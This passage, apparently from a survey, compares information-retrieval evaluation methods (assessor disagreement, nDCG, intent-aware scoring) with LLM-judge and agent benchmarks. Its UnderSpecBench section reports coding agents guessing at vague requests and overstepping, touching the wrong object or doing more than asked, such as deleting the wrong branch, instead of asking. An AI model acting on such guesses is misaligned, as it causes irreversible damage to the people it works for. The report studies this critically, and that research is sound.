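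Lenient assessors distort system rankings more than strict ones, probably because relevant documents are rare. Take a pool of 1,000 documents of which 80 are relevant, about the proportion that the topic authors accepted in TREC-4. A strict assessor who misses a quarter of the relevant documents still leaves 60 correct ones to score against. A lenient assessor who accepts all 80 and one in ten of the rest adds 92 wrong ones, so more than half of the "relevant" documents are mistakes. Systems then gain or lose depending on which of those 92 they retrieve, so the effective error rate differs between systems even though the same assessor judges them all.

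Agents succeed on a much larger share of tasks than that, so a stricter grader isn't always the safer choice. Suppose two agents have the same true success rate, p, but the grader's specificity is 0.10 lower for one of them. That agent's measured success rate rises by 0.10 × (1 − p) relative to the other's, which is nine percentage points if both succeed on 10% of tasks and one point if both succeed on 90%. A 0.10 difference in sensitivity instead creates a gap of one point at the low success rate and nine at the high one.

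A strict grader suits a benchmark that agents mostly fail. On a benchmark they have nearly solved, the greater danger is that the grader penalizes one agent for tending to choose an acceptable reading that the grader's builders had not thought of. As a remedy in retrieval evaluation, Carterette and Soboroff suggested counting a document as relevant only if at least two assessors accept it. This rule makes judgments stricter, so using it to grade agents carries the same risk on benchmarks they have nearly solved.

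### One verdict per task

A search topic also has many more judgments than an agent task. The TREC-8 collection contains 86,830 judgments for 50 topics, according to Otero and colleagues, with an average of 1,736 per topic and a minimum of 1,046. A single run of an agent on a task often yields one yes-or-no judgment. An error in judging one of a search system's first 100 results changes its precision over those results by one percentage point, but an error in a yes-or-no judgment of an agent's run turns a failure into a success or the reverse.

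Search evaluations score every system against the same relevance judgments, so if an assessor wrongly accepts a document, every system that retrieved it gets the credit. An LLM judge assesses each agent's work separately, so even purely random errors can favour one agent over another.

For example, suppose one agent satisfied the requester on 60 of 100 tasks and another on 55, and the grader has s = c = 0.9 for both and errs independently each time. The better agent should score four points higher on average, but the grader's errors alone give the difference a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so the order is wrong about one time in six. Adding tasks reduces the effect of random errors like these. With 500 tasks and the same true rates, the standard deviation falls to 1.9 points and the order is wrong only about 2% of the time.

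MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and text passages with its own leaderboards, has a close equivalent of the single verdict. *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (2021) reports that 94% of the nearly seven thousand queries in MS MARCO's passage-ranking development set have only one known relevant passage, and that none has more than four. The leaderboards use mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first known relevant passage across all queries. A system that puts an equally good but unlisted passage first and the listed one second gets 0.5 for that query instead of 1, while an agent that reaches an acceptable but unlisted final state usually gets no credit.

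### Two groups of annotators, one ranking

A ranking can stay the same even when many verdicts are wrong or disputed, and *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines how reassuring this is. Its main data set, MultiPref, contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from pairs of language models, drawn from six models in total. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts rated which answer was better in each comparison. They rated answers to prompts, not the work of agents, and neither group can be assumed to know what a real requester wanted.

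The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the comparisons, and for these the experts' verdict depends on the rule for breaking ties. Jha's main analysis avoids this problem by using only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. Even on these, the experts and crowdworkers gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. In a second data set (MT-Bench), the benchmark's authors and recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 such comparisons.

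The 9.2% figure isn't quite a floor, because across the full data it ranges from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the tie rule. The lowest value comes from counting every split group as undecided. Jha calls 9.2% a floor because people tend to be unanimous on the easier items. The groups' verdicts differed on about half of the comparisons, whether the two models were similar in quality or far apart.

Expert and crowdworker verdicts put the six models in the same order in both data sets. Where crowdworkers reversed the experts' verdicts, the reversals in a model's favour mostly cancelled those against it. In MultiPref, switching from experts to crowdworkers moved the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, while the gaps between neighbouring models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha estimates that the difference between two models' shifts has a standard deviation of 2.6 points.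 On that estimate, the pair 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of trading places.

When more models share the same range of scores, the gaps between them are smaller and their ranks are more likely to change. Jha held the size of the shifts and the 20-point range from best to worst constant, and spaced different numbers of models evenly across that range. With six models, 4.0 points apart, changing the annotators has a 0.28 chance of changing at least one model's rank. The chance rises to 0.86 with ten models, 2.2 points apart, and to 0.9997 with twenty.

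These estimates assume that the shifts are normally distributed and independent across models, and Jha had only six models to measure them on. Jha checked the estimates by resampling the real comparisons and also got a displacement rate of 28% for six models. This match is weak support because the calculated 28% is for evenly spaced models, and the real ones aren't. One real pair alone had a 38% chance of swapping, so under the same assumptions the chance for the whole leaderboard must be at least 38%. With the actual gaps, it is about 61%. The resampling must be measuring something different, and the figures for larger leaderboards are best treated as rough.

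Fitting more models into the same range brings their scores closer together, so rank changes almost certainly become more likely. Evenly spaced scores are also the most favourable case, and real leaderboards have clusters. But a single swap anywhere in the ranking counts as a displacement. Under Jha's assumptions, about two of the 45 pairs on the ten-model leaderboard would change order, giving a τ of around 0.90. Retrieval researchers would call that ranking stable, but it would be little help to somebody choosing between the top two models if they were one of the pairs that swapped.

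The tie-breaking rule affected the ranking more than the choice of annotators did. Jha tried five rules for settling split votes. Four of them, including one that favoured the answer labelled B, left the ranking unchanged. The fifth, which favoured A, changed the positions of four of the six models and lowered τ to 0.47. Jha therefore attributes the change to a lean towards B in the data, not to the annotators.

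Jha also tested whether LLM judges agree more with the crowd or with the experts. Three open-weight judges, two Qwen models and one Gemma model, each rated 2,500 comparisons with the answers in both orders. Where a judge gave the same verdict in both orders, all three agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. Agreement with either group was low, between 43% and 54%.

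This lean towards the crowd is small and somewhat fragile. Jha's main estimates, using a method committed to in advance, were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three confidence intervals touched zero. The order of the answers had a much larger effect, since swapping them reversed the verdict on 45% of items for one judge and about 24% for the other two. Still, if a judge leans towards one group at all, anyone claiming that it "agrees with humans" 80% of the time should specify which humans.

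### Running the same judge again

Having a judge rate the same work twice can reveal its random errors but not its consistent ones. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four LLM judges rate the same stored answers from ten models ten times. The judges' versions were fixed, and their temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, was zero. In two of the three benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), a judge compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model. The exact rates may not carry over to agents, because the judges are older than the best models of late 2026 and the tasks are single prompts that require no actions.

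In these Arena-Hard results, ranges reflect different ways of breaking exact ties. Neighbouring models count as unresolved if the higher-ranked one stays ahead in fewer than 95% of resamples of the prompts and runs.

| Judge | Verdicts that differ between two runs | Pairs of runs with a different top three | Pairs of runs with a different top five | Unresolved neighbours, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
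| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 0% | 0% | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0% | 36–56% | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 51–62% | 38% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 0% | 53% | 7 |

Gemini changed its verdict at least once on only 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, but on those comparisons any two runs gave different verdicts about 40% of the time.

Missing context made the judges' scores less consistent. The third benchmark, MT-Bench, consists of two-part conversations, and Ayyagari had the judges score each second reply without showing them the first part. For example, they would see a request to revise "your previous answer" but not the answer itself. Gemini's scores for these second replies varied about twice as much from run to run as its scores for the first replies.

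All four judges put the same model first in every run. Random errors mostly cancelled over hundreds of prompts and changed the order only where models were nearly tied. On AlpacaEval, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% and swapped places in four of Gemini's ten runs. Haiku hardly ever changed a verdict, but its top five still varied because the models in fifth and sixth place were nearly tied.

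The last column of the table mostly reflects the benchmark's small size (500 prompts) rather than noise from the judges. When Ayyagari removed the run-to-run noise and resampled only the prompts, the number of unresolved neighbours stayed the same for three judges and fell by one for Sonnet 4.5. Ayyagari concludes that Arena-Hard does not support claims based on leads under three points. If uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, the equivalent margin on a 100-task benchmark would be nearly seven points, which is wider than many gaps near the top of a leaderboard.

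Ayyagari recommends running each judge at least five times, using judges from at least two model families, and treating neighbouring models in the ranking as tied when a test on the same prompts can't separate them. Using different model families matters most for systematic errors, because switching judges changed the ranking far more than re-running the same one. On Arena-Hard, two runs of the same judge had an average τ of between 0.90 and 0.98. Between different judges, τ ranged from 0.87 down to 0.42, and a τ of 0.42 means that about 13 of the 45 pairs of models are in opposite orders. The judges agreed more on AlpacaEval, with τ between 0.87 and 0.96.

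Ayyagari also listed 15 expected orderings, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge that rated them. Ayyagari chose this small set by hand, so the proportions are weak evidence about other orderings. The low agreement on Arena-Hard may reflect differences in how harshly judges treat unfinished answers, since about 13% of the answers there hit a length limit and broke off.

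One of the failed orderings may reflect a judge making different errors for different models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both a judge and one of the models being ranked, and it was the only judge to place Gemini above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard. All three Claude judges ranked Qwen higher. Gemini may favour its own answers, or the judges may have treated unfinished answers differently. Ayyagari did not distinguish between these explanations and collected no human verdicts that could show which order is right. Gemini ranked itself above Qwen in all ten runs, so repeating the test with Gemini alone would not have revealed the problem.

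## One request, several possible intents

The person who makes an ambiguous request can clarify what they meant, but someone else who types the same words may want something different. The same work can then satisfy only one of them.

Test collections assume that each request expresses one need. Verhoeff and colleagues objected to this assumption early on, and Spärck-Jones, Robertson and Sanderson (2007), in *Ambiguous requests*, argued again that it was far from true, citing experience with search engines. Clarke, Kolla and colleagues (2008), in *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, give the example of the query "UPS", which someone may type to track a package sent by United Parcel Service, shop for an uninterruptible power supply, or find the University of Puget Sound. A TREC assessor would judge the results by a narrative that the search engine isn't given, so pages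 about any of the three could be the relevant ones. In practice TREC would reject such an obviously ambiguous topic, though search engines still have to handle queries like it.

When a query could express several needs, retrieval researchers have either written out the intended need in full, so that every assessor judges by the same text, or scored the system against all the possible needs.

### Writing the need out

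A full TREC topic has a title, a narrative and a description of what the searcher has in mind. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (Keller, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) treats a topic T as one random draw from the ways of expressing a need I, written T ~ P(T | I). The topic doesn't uniquely identify the need, because different needs can be expressed in the same words.

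Many newer collections contain only logged queries, without descriptions or narratives. Keller and colleagues had language models write these, then had four open-weight models judge documents with and without the added text. The results below are for the TREC Deep Learning queries of 2019 and 2020. Agreement is measured by Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two assessors.

| What the LLM assessors saw | Agreement, 2019 | Agreement, 2020 | Judged relevant, 2019 | Judged relevant, 2020 |
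|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 0.39 | 0.43 | 71% | 63% |
| Query and description | 0.42 | 0.46 | 66% | 58% |
| Query and narrative | 0.44 | 0.47 | 60% | 52% |
| Query, description and narrative | 0.43 | 0.49 | 60% | 51% |
| (Human assessors) | – | – | 44% | 32% |

When the user's need was written out, the models agreed more and accepted fewer documents, though still many more than people did. System rankings also became slightly more stable. To test how the collection would work for a new system, Keller and colleagues removed the documents that only one team had contributed and ranked the systems again. When they scored the first 1,000 results, the correlation between the old and new rankings rose from 0.755 with queries alone to 0.776 with full topics for 2019, and from 0.878 to 0.910 for 2020.

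But agreement among the models doesn't show that they were judging by the right need. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, had a kappa of 0.41 with the human assessors on the 2019 queries when it saw only the query. When it used a topic that a model had written from the query alone, kappa fell to 0.37. On Robust04, an older collection with narratives written by people, kappa was 0.56 with the human topics and 0.31 with topics written from the query alone. Kappa rose to 0.46 on the 2019 queries and 0.42 on Robust04 when the model that wrote the topic also saw one document the human assessors had accepted and one they had rejected. Those two documents contain information about what the assessor wanted that isn't in the query.

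A benchmark builder who has a language model expand a vague request into a detailed specification should expect something similar. Graders will agree more because they all read the same invented details, but the specification will be no closer to what a requester wanted unless the builder used some evidence from requesters.

### Scoring against several intents

Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues (2009), in *Diversifying Search Results*, kept the ambiguity and changed the score. Their example is the query "Flash", which could mean Adobe's Flash player, the adventure hero Flash Gordon or a village in Britain. If P(intent | query) is the share of users who mean each one, the intent-aware score of a list of results is

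score(results) = Σ P(intent | query) × score(results | intent)

where the sum runs over all the intents and "score" can be any ordinary retrieval measure. In their worked example, two intents have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and a list of five results scores 0.74 under one and 0.66 under the other. Its intent-aware score is 0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.66 = 0.72. The highest possible score is below 1 unless one ordering happens to be the best for every intent.

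Agrawal and colleagues mostly used an automatic classifier to get the probabilities, but in one experiment they used crowdworkers. Seven workers saw each of 200 queries and picked the likeliest of three categories. They disagreed on more than 70% of the queries, counting any query where even one of the seven dissented. That figure is not an estimate for queries in general, because the researchers had chosen queries with at least three categories.

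α-nDCG, the measure that Clarke and colleagues proposed, rewards variety without needing those probabilities. They break a need down into "nuggets", which are facts or other yes-or-no properties of a document, such as being the university's home page. A document earns credit for each nugget it contains, but the credit shrinks with each earlier document that contained the same one:

gain = Σ (1 − α)^(number of earlier documents with that nugget)

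With α = 0.5, the first document containing a nugget scores 1 for it, the next scores 0.5 and the third scores 0.25. The measure then discounts these gains by rank and divides the total by the best achievable total. In the derivation, α is the probability that an assessor is right when they find a nugget in a document, so a repeated nugget keeps some value because the earlier finding may have been wrong. The simple version treats all nuggets as equally likely to be wanted. Clarke and colleagues note that this can favour an obscure reading if it has many more nuggets than the popular one.

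*Evaluating Diversified Search Results Using Per-Intent Graded Relevance* compared many diversity measures on TREC data and found that, with the right one, experiments were as reliable as traditional ones with the same number of topics. Its results favored the D♯-measures, a later family, over both α-nDCG and the intent-aware scores.

Agrawal and colleagues also give the probability that a set of results S includes at least one that satisfies the user. If V(d | intent) is the chance that document d satisfies someone with that intent, the probability is

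Σ P(intent | query) × [1 − Π (1 − V(d | intent))]

where the product runs over the documents in S. Adding a document for a neglected intent raises this number, while a sixth page about the Flash player hardly changes it. An agent that delivers one outcome is like a search engine that returns one document. The formula then shrinks to Σ P(intent | request) × V(outcome | intent), which is the agent's expected intent satisfaction.

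### One request with three readings

Suppose 100 people at a company each ask an agent to "make a table of last year's travel spending", and 50 mean the calendar year, 30 mean the financial year and 20 mean the past twelve months. The only mistake the agents in the table below make is using a different period from the one the person meant.

| | Answer key: calendar year | Answer key: financial year | Answer key: past twelve months | Expected intent satisfaction |
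|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the calendar year | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Uses the financial year | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Asks, and gets no reply | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks, and gets a clear reply | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A grader with a single answer key gives a guess full marks or none, depending on what the task writer had in mind. If the task writer works in accounts and puts the financial year in the key, the agent that would satisfy 30 people scores higher than the one that would satisfy 50. The agent that asks which year the user means gets the best score or the worst, depending on whether the benchmark replies.

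A single answer key can be unbiased if authors choose their readings in the same proportions as real requesters. Half the keys for such requests would then use the most likely reading, 30% the second most likely and 20% the least likely. Averaged over many tasks, the score would equal expected intent satisfaction, but it would be noisier. With 20 such requests, an agent that always took the most likely reading would score lower than one that always took the second most likely about one time in eight. With 100 requests, that would happen about one time in a hundred.

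### What a clarifying question is worth

Asking costs the requester some time, and the reply may not help. Let p be the probability of the likeliest reading, a the chance that asking leads to the right outcome, and k the cost of the interruption as a fraction of what the finished task is worth. Asking is better than guessing when

a − k > p

With a = 0.95 and k = 0.05, asking is worth 0.90, so an agent should ask whenever p is below 0.90. Guessing on the travel request is worth only 0.50. On a request that 97% of people mean in the same way, asking is worth seven points less than guessing. A benchmark therefore needs clear requests as well as ambiguous ones to detect an agent that asks about everything. The value of k depends on the person, since someone who only wants a draft may prefer a reasonable guess.

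The same arithmetic can measure the value of a clarifying question, which is the rise in expected satisfaction that its answer makes possible, before subtracting anything for inconvenience to the user. If the agent asks "Which twelve months do you mean?", a clear answer raises expected satisfaction from 0.5 to 1. If it asks "Do you mean the calendar year?", 50 people in 100 say yes. Guessing the financial year for the other 50 satisfies 30 of them, which brings expected satisfaction to 0.8. Asking "Do you mean the past twelve months?" raises it to only 0.7, and asking about the currency leaves it at 0.5 if everybody wants the same one.

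None of the three agent benchmarks below scores questions this way, and they differ in how they treat an agent that asks.

### One answer key for seven versions of a task

*AM-Bench* contains 48 tasks adapted from two earlier benchmarks. Each has a fully specified version and six underspecified ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. All seven versions keep the same answer key. The experiment ran each version three times with every combination of five models and four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context. A run succeeds if the agent completes the intended task and breaks none of the intended constraints, including any that the request left out.

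| Version of the task | Completed | Success | Estimated success if questions had been answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

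The drop from 76.5% is large, but bad judgment by the agents doesn't explain all of it. In one task, the original instruction is to count the lines in a file. The ambiguous-goal version is to provide a suitable summary instead, and the missing-goal version identifies the file but not what to produce. An agent that sensibly reports what the file contains has no particular reason to count its lines.

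The last row is even harder to interpret. Agents finished the task in 77.5% of 2,880 runs and broke an unstated rule every time. In a scheduling task, for example, the request no longer mentions that some material is off limits. A careful assistant infers some unstated rules, such as not reading other people's passwords, so it isn't necessarily unfair to count these runs as failures. But when all 20 combinations of model and harness score zero, the more likely explanation is that the tasks gave too few clues about the rules. Identical scores also can't show which agent is more careful.

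GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates on the full versions but ranked fourth and fifth of the five models on the underspecified ones. They may handle vague requests badly, or they may make reasonable guesses that differ from the authors'. Scoring against a single answer key can't distinguish between these explanations.

Questions got no reply in the experiment, so an agent that stopped to ask usually failed. The last column of the table estimates what the results would have been with replies. For each run in which the agent asked something, the estimate uses the average result of the same model and harness on the full version of that task. This assumes that any question brings back all the missing information, and that the agent then works as well as if it had known everything from the start. An agent that asked about a file's name when the goal was missing would therefore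 get the same credit as one that asked about the goal.

Even so, the estimate shows how much success rates depend on replies to the agent's questions. Agents asked questions in 26.6% of underspecified runs with the NullClaw harness, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. NullClaw's success rate was 2.3 percentage points lower than the Codex harness's without replies, but an estimated 6.4 points higher with them.

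### Deleting "the old one"

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) tests agents on requests where a wrong guess can do damage. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, covers 69 kinds of routine job for maintaining software and the systems it runs on, such as deleting stale branches or undoing a release. Each job has 32 wordings, for 2,208 prompts in total. The wordings vary three things separately: how clearly the request states the action (four levels), how precisely it identifies the object (four levels, from a full name down to phrases like "the old one"), and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared systems (two levels). The files, tools and intended action are the same for every wording of a job.

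A script compares the system before and after each run. The run is a safe success if the agent did the intended thing to the intended object and nothing more. It is an overstep if the agent touched the wrong object or did more than necessary. If the agent didn't act, an LLM judge decides from its last message whether it asked a question, refused or just stopped.

Naming the object mattered most. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that succeeded safely fell from 67.9% when the request fully named the object to 8.6% when it described the object most vaguely. Making the action less clear lowered that share from 50.9% to 29.4%, but this comparison doesn't test vagueness alone, because the less clear wordings also hinted that the agent was working on a live system. The possible damage barely affected whether agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained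 and in 64.0% when it would spread.

| Agent | Safe success | Overstep | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode with Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

These figures are shares of all runs, whereas the overstep range of 55.8% to 67.8% in the paper's abstract covers only runs in which the agent acted. These models are weaker than the best of late 2026, so the design is likely to stay useful longer than the percentages.

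The agent with DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes of the five, but it also overstepped most and hardly ever asked questions. Suppose a safe success adds 1 point and an overstep subtracts w. Claude Code with Haiku then scores higher once w exceeds (36.8 − 21.4)/(46.3 − 27.0) = 0.8, even if questions earn nothing. Deleting the wrong production data surely does more than 0.8 times as much harm as deleting the right data does good. A success score omits that harm because it gives zero to both a destructive guess and a sensible question.

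Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their script accepts only one intended action for each job, so an agent may occasionally get no credit for a defensible action. But much of their criticism doesn't depend on which object they had in mind. If "the old one" fits several branches, deleting any of them without asking risks deleting the wrong one.

### A simulated user who never wants the default

*AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents can ask the user questions and get answers. It has 240 tasks in 25 phone apps, and the intent behind each task is a list of separate requirements. In one example, the user wants a Filet-O-Fish meal from McDonald's, with a medium Coke Zero, without ice. The "detailed" version of the request describes every step in the app. The "standard" version gives only the requirements, the "incomplete" version asks for a Filet-O-Fish meal,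 and the "ambiguous" version asks for a hamburger meal. A language model with the full list plays the user. It answers questions about missing requirements and says it has no preference about anything not on the list.

Sun and colleagues report both the average share of requirements met and the share of tasks with every requirement met. An agent that orders the right meal but with an ordinary Coke and ice meets one of three requirements and fails the task. Across all four versions, the phone agent AutoGLM, which couldn't ask questions, met 48.3% of requirements and fully succeeded on 35.4% of tasks. The best agent that could ask, a version of Fairy, met nearly the same share of requirements, 48.7%, but fully succeeded on 40.4% of tasks. AutoGLM's success rate on the ambiguous requests was zero.

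A design rule explains much of that zero. Whenever a request may leave a detail out, Sun and colleagues set the hidden value to something other than the app's default, so that an agent can't succeed by luck when it leaves the settings alone. For example, if the app defaults to Coke, the user wants Coke Zero. The rule is a reasonable way to test whether agents find out what they don't know, but it means the benchmark doesn't reflect how often real users want the default. If 70% of people who order that meal are happy with the default drink, an agent that leaves it alone satisfies 70% of them on that point but gets no credit for it in the benchmark.

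The same rule weakens another result. Sun and colleagues reran the incomplete tasks on which Fairy had succeeded, this time with its questions switched off. Success fell from 100% to zero, which they present as evidence that interaction is necessary. But because the hidden values avoid the defaults, Fairy was almost certain to fail without asking.

The benchmark also measures the agent's questions by information gain and dialogue compliance. Information gain is the share of the missing requirements that the agent recovers by asking. Dialogue compliance is the share of its questions that break none of four rules. A question breaks a rule if it repeats something already settled, requests a choice without giving options, seeks approval for a trivial step such as pressing a button, or concerns something outside the hidden list. Fairy recovered the most missing requirements, 17.7%, and 73.7% of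 its questions were compliant. An agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B scored higher on compliance, at 88.9%, but recovered only 2.4%. Compliance means little without information gain, because an agent can follow the rules while rarely asking anything useful.

Information gain roughly measures a question's value, but it counts every missing requirement equally, and the choice of meal presumably matters more to most people than the ice. The rule about questions outside the hidden list is also doubtful. If the list omits the delivery address, an agent that asks about the address loses points, although many customers would be glad it asked. Three experts checked a sample of 100 runs and largely agreed with the automatic scores, but they used the same list, so their agreement doesn't show that it contains what customers care about.

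### The author's reading or everybody's

All three benchmarks compare the agent's work with an intent that the agent can't see. A high score shows that the agent inferred the benchmark author's interpretation of the request. How the author chose that interpretation determines whether the score also shows that the agent would serve the people who type such requests.

There are good reasons to use a hidden reference. A real request comes from one person with one purpose, and an answer for the calendar year doesn't help someone who wanted the financial year, even if most people would have wanted the calendar year. Real requests also come with clues in files, the user's calendar or earlier messages, and a hidden reference tests whether the agent uses them. A simulated user needs a definite intent to answer questions consistently. The alternative, an expected score across possible intents, requires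 probabilities that hardly anyone knows, so it may rest on made-up numbers.

A company that deploys an agent to thousands of people cares how many of them the agent will satisfy. But scoring against a hidden reference can pass an odd guess that happens to match the task author's and fail the guess that would have satisfied most people.

Expected intent satisfaction doesn't show whether an agent keeps failing the same users. On the travel request, always assuming the calendar year gets the best score possible for an agent that can't ask, but it fails the half of requesters who mean the financial year every time. If those requesters all work in one department, all the failures fall on that department. Reporting the score for each intent alongside the average would reveal this.

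The disagreement matters less if authors take their hidden intents from real requesters instead of inventing them. Where that isn't possible, they could at least show each underspecified request, with its files, to a few people and ask what they would want done. Agrawal and colleagues did something similar for search, using seven crowdworkers per query. Asking seven people about each of the 288 underspecified versions in *AM-Bench* would produce 2,016 short answers. These people would only be substitutes for requesters who have the need themselves, but if none of the seven mentions the line count, failing to produce it doesn't show that an agent misunderstands people.

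## Degrees of success: graded judgments and partial credit

Sun and colleagues compared two phone agents that met almost the same share of users' requirements, but one fully completed five percentage points more tasks. Which score matters more depends on how useful a partial success is to the requester. Search researchers faced a similar question when they had to decide how relevant a document must be to count as relevant.

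### Why relevance acquired grades

Cranfield II had five grades of relevance, but TREC's early collections recorded only whether a document was relevant, and one sentence on the topic was enough to qualify. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques*, objected that such judgments can make a sloppy search system look as good as an excellent one.

Sormunen (2002), in *Liberal relevance criteria of TREC*, reported on a project in which six master's students re-judged documents for 38 TREC topics on a four-point scale. A "marginal" document pointed to the topic but contained nothing beyond the topic statement. Of the 2,772 documents that TREC had accepted, the students graded 25% irrelevant, 36% marginal, 26% fairly relevant and 13% highly relevant.

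A low bar for relevance suits some users. After a talk about TREC in 2000, an audience member who worked for the UK intelligence community told Sanderson that analysts in his organisation used the same definition of relevance. But most people searching the web want a few good pages, and Sanderson notes that the methods best at finding highly relevant documents differed from those best at finding everything relevant. Microsoft, Yahoo! and Google all used graded judgments internally.

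### Discounted cumulative gain

To use grades in a score, Järvelin and Kekäläinen give each grade a number of points, called its gain, and add up the gains of the documents a system returns. Because users are less likely to reach documents further down the list, they divide each gain by the logarithm of its rank. If gᵢ is the gain at rank i, discounted cumulative gain over the first n results is

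DCG(n) = g₁ + Σ gᵢ / log₂ i

where the sum runs from rank 2 to rank n. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible ordering gives the normalized form, nDCG, which is 1 for a perfect list.

Suppose a topic has two relevant documents, with gains of 3 and 2. One system returns them at ranks 1 and 3, with an irrelevant document between them, and its DCG is 3 + 0 + 2/1.58 = 4.26. Another returns the irrelevant document first, then the document worth 2, then the one worth 3, and its DCG is 0 + 2/1 + 3/1.58 = 3.89. The ideal order gives 3 + 2/1 = 5, so the nDCG values are 0.85 and 0.78, although both systems have a precision of 2/3.

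Järvelin and Kekäläinen call the choice of gains "inherently quite arbitrary", but they point out that treating all relevant documents as equal is arbitrary too. They tried three sets of gains on five TREC-7 systems, using 20 of the re-judged topics. The table shows nDCG averaged over the first 200 ranks.

| Gains, from irrelevant to highly relevant | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
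| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.292 | 0.294 | 0.287 | 0.335 | 0.331 |
| 0, 1, 10, 100 | 0.211 | 0.238 | 0.236 | 0.279 | 0.247 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.192 | 0.220 | 0.223 | 0.259 | 0.224 |

System D came first and E second under all three sets of gains, although D's lead grew from 0.004 to 0.035. The order of the bottom three changed from B, A, C to C, B, A, but their scores in the first row were so close that the change means little. The discount had a larger effect than the grades. Without the discount, E beat D under all three sets of gains.

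An agent delivers one outcome per task, so the discount disappears and only the choice of gains remains. Normalizing can still matter. Sanderson describes a case in which a topic with three highly relevant documents and a topic with three partially relevant ones both get an nDCG of 1, because the system did as well as it could on each, even though users are presumably less satisfied with the results for the second topic.

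### A grade as a prediction about someone else

In *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement*, Demeester, Aly and colleagues (2015) sought a firmer basis for the gain values assigned to relevance grades. They describe the weights in earlier work by Voorhees and by Kekäläinen (2005) as speculated or heuristic. Their Predicted Relevance Model replaces each grade with the probability that a random user would consider the result relevant, given that one assessor gave it that grade.

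They estimated these probabilities from a 2013 TREC track in which students graded results from 157 web search engines. A second student had independently graded about 7,000 of the pages. If "relevant" means worthy of the top grade, the gain for grade i is

P(top | i) = grade-i judgments where the other assessor gave the top grade / all grade-i judgments

The table gives this probability along with those for two more lenient definitions of relevance.

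| One assessor's grade | Other gives the top grade | Other gives one of the top two | Other gives any grade above "not relevant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Highly relevant | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Minimally relevant | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Not relevant | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

For a user who wants only the best pages, a "highly relevant" grade is worth about half as much as a top grade (0.27/0.53). Järvelin and Kekäläinen's steepest graded scheme made it worth a tenth as much. For a user who is satisfied with anything on the subject, the two grades are worth nearly the same (0.88/0.93). Evaluators can therefore derive the weights from the data, but only after deciding what satisfies the user.

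The table also helps to reconcile two findings about disagreement. *The influence of relevance levels on the effectiveness of interactive information retrieval* (Vakkari and Sormunen, 2004) reports an experiment in which 26 searchers could identify nearly all the highly relevant documents, whereas Demeester and colleagues found strong disagreement at the top of the scale. Both findings can hold because people may agree that a page is good but disagree about whether it deserves the highest grade.

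To estimate how many top results a system returns, the model adds up the probabilities. If an assessor gives ten results four top grades, three "highly relevant", two "minimally relevant" and one "not relevant", the usual count is 4. The expected count for another person is

4 × 0.53 + 3 × 0.27 + 2 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.01 = 3.02

In the 2013 track, systems chose which search engines to consult for each query. An artificial system that always chose the three best engines returned 12.98 top results per query according to a single assessor, but an estimated 9.02 for a random user. One of the weakest systems had a higher estimate (0.66) than its assessor count (0.42) because it returned more near-misses than top results. The rankings under the two measures were similar (τ = 0.93), though a few adjacent systems switched order. For example, one system led another by 1.16 to 0.92 in the assessor's count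 but trailed it by 0.91 to 1.17 in the estimate for a random user.

The model probably shrinks the best system's score too much, making the 9.02 an underestimate. Demeester and colleagues found that a top grade was more likely to be confirmed when the result came from one of the better search engines, but they applied the same average probabilities to every system. Their "random user" is also a second student, so the model describes users only if assessors can put themselves in a user's place.

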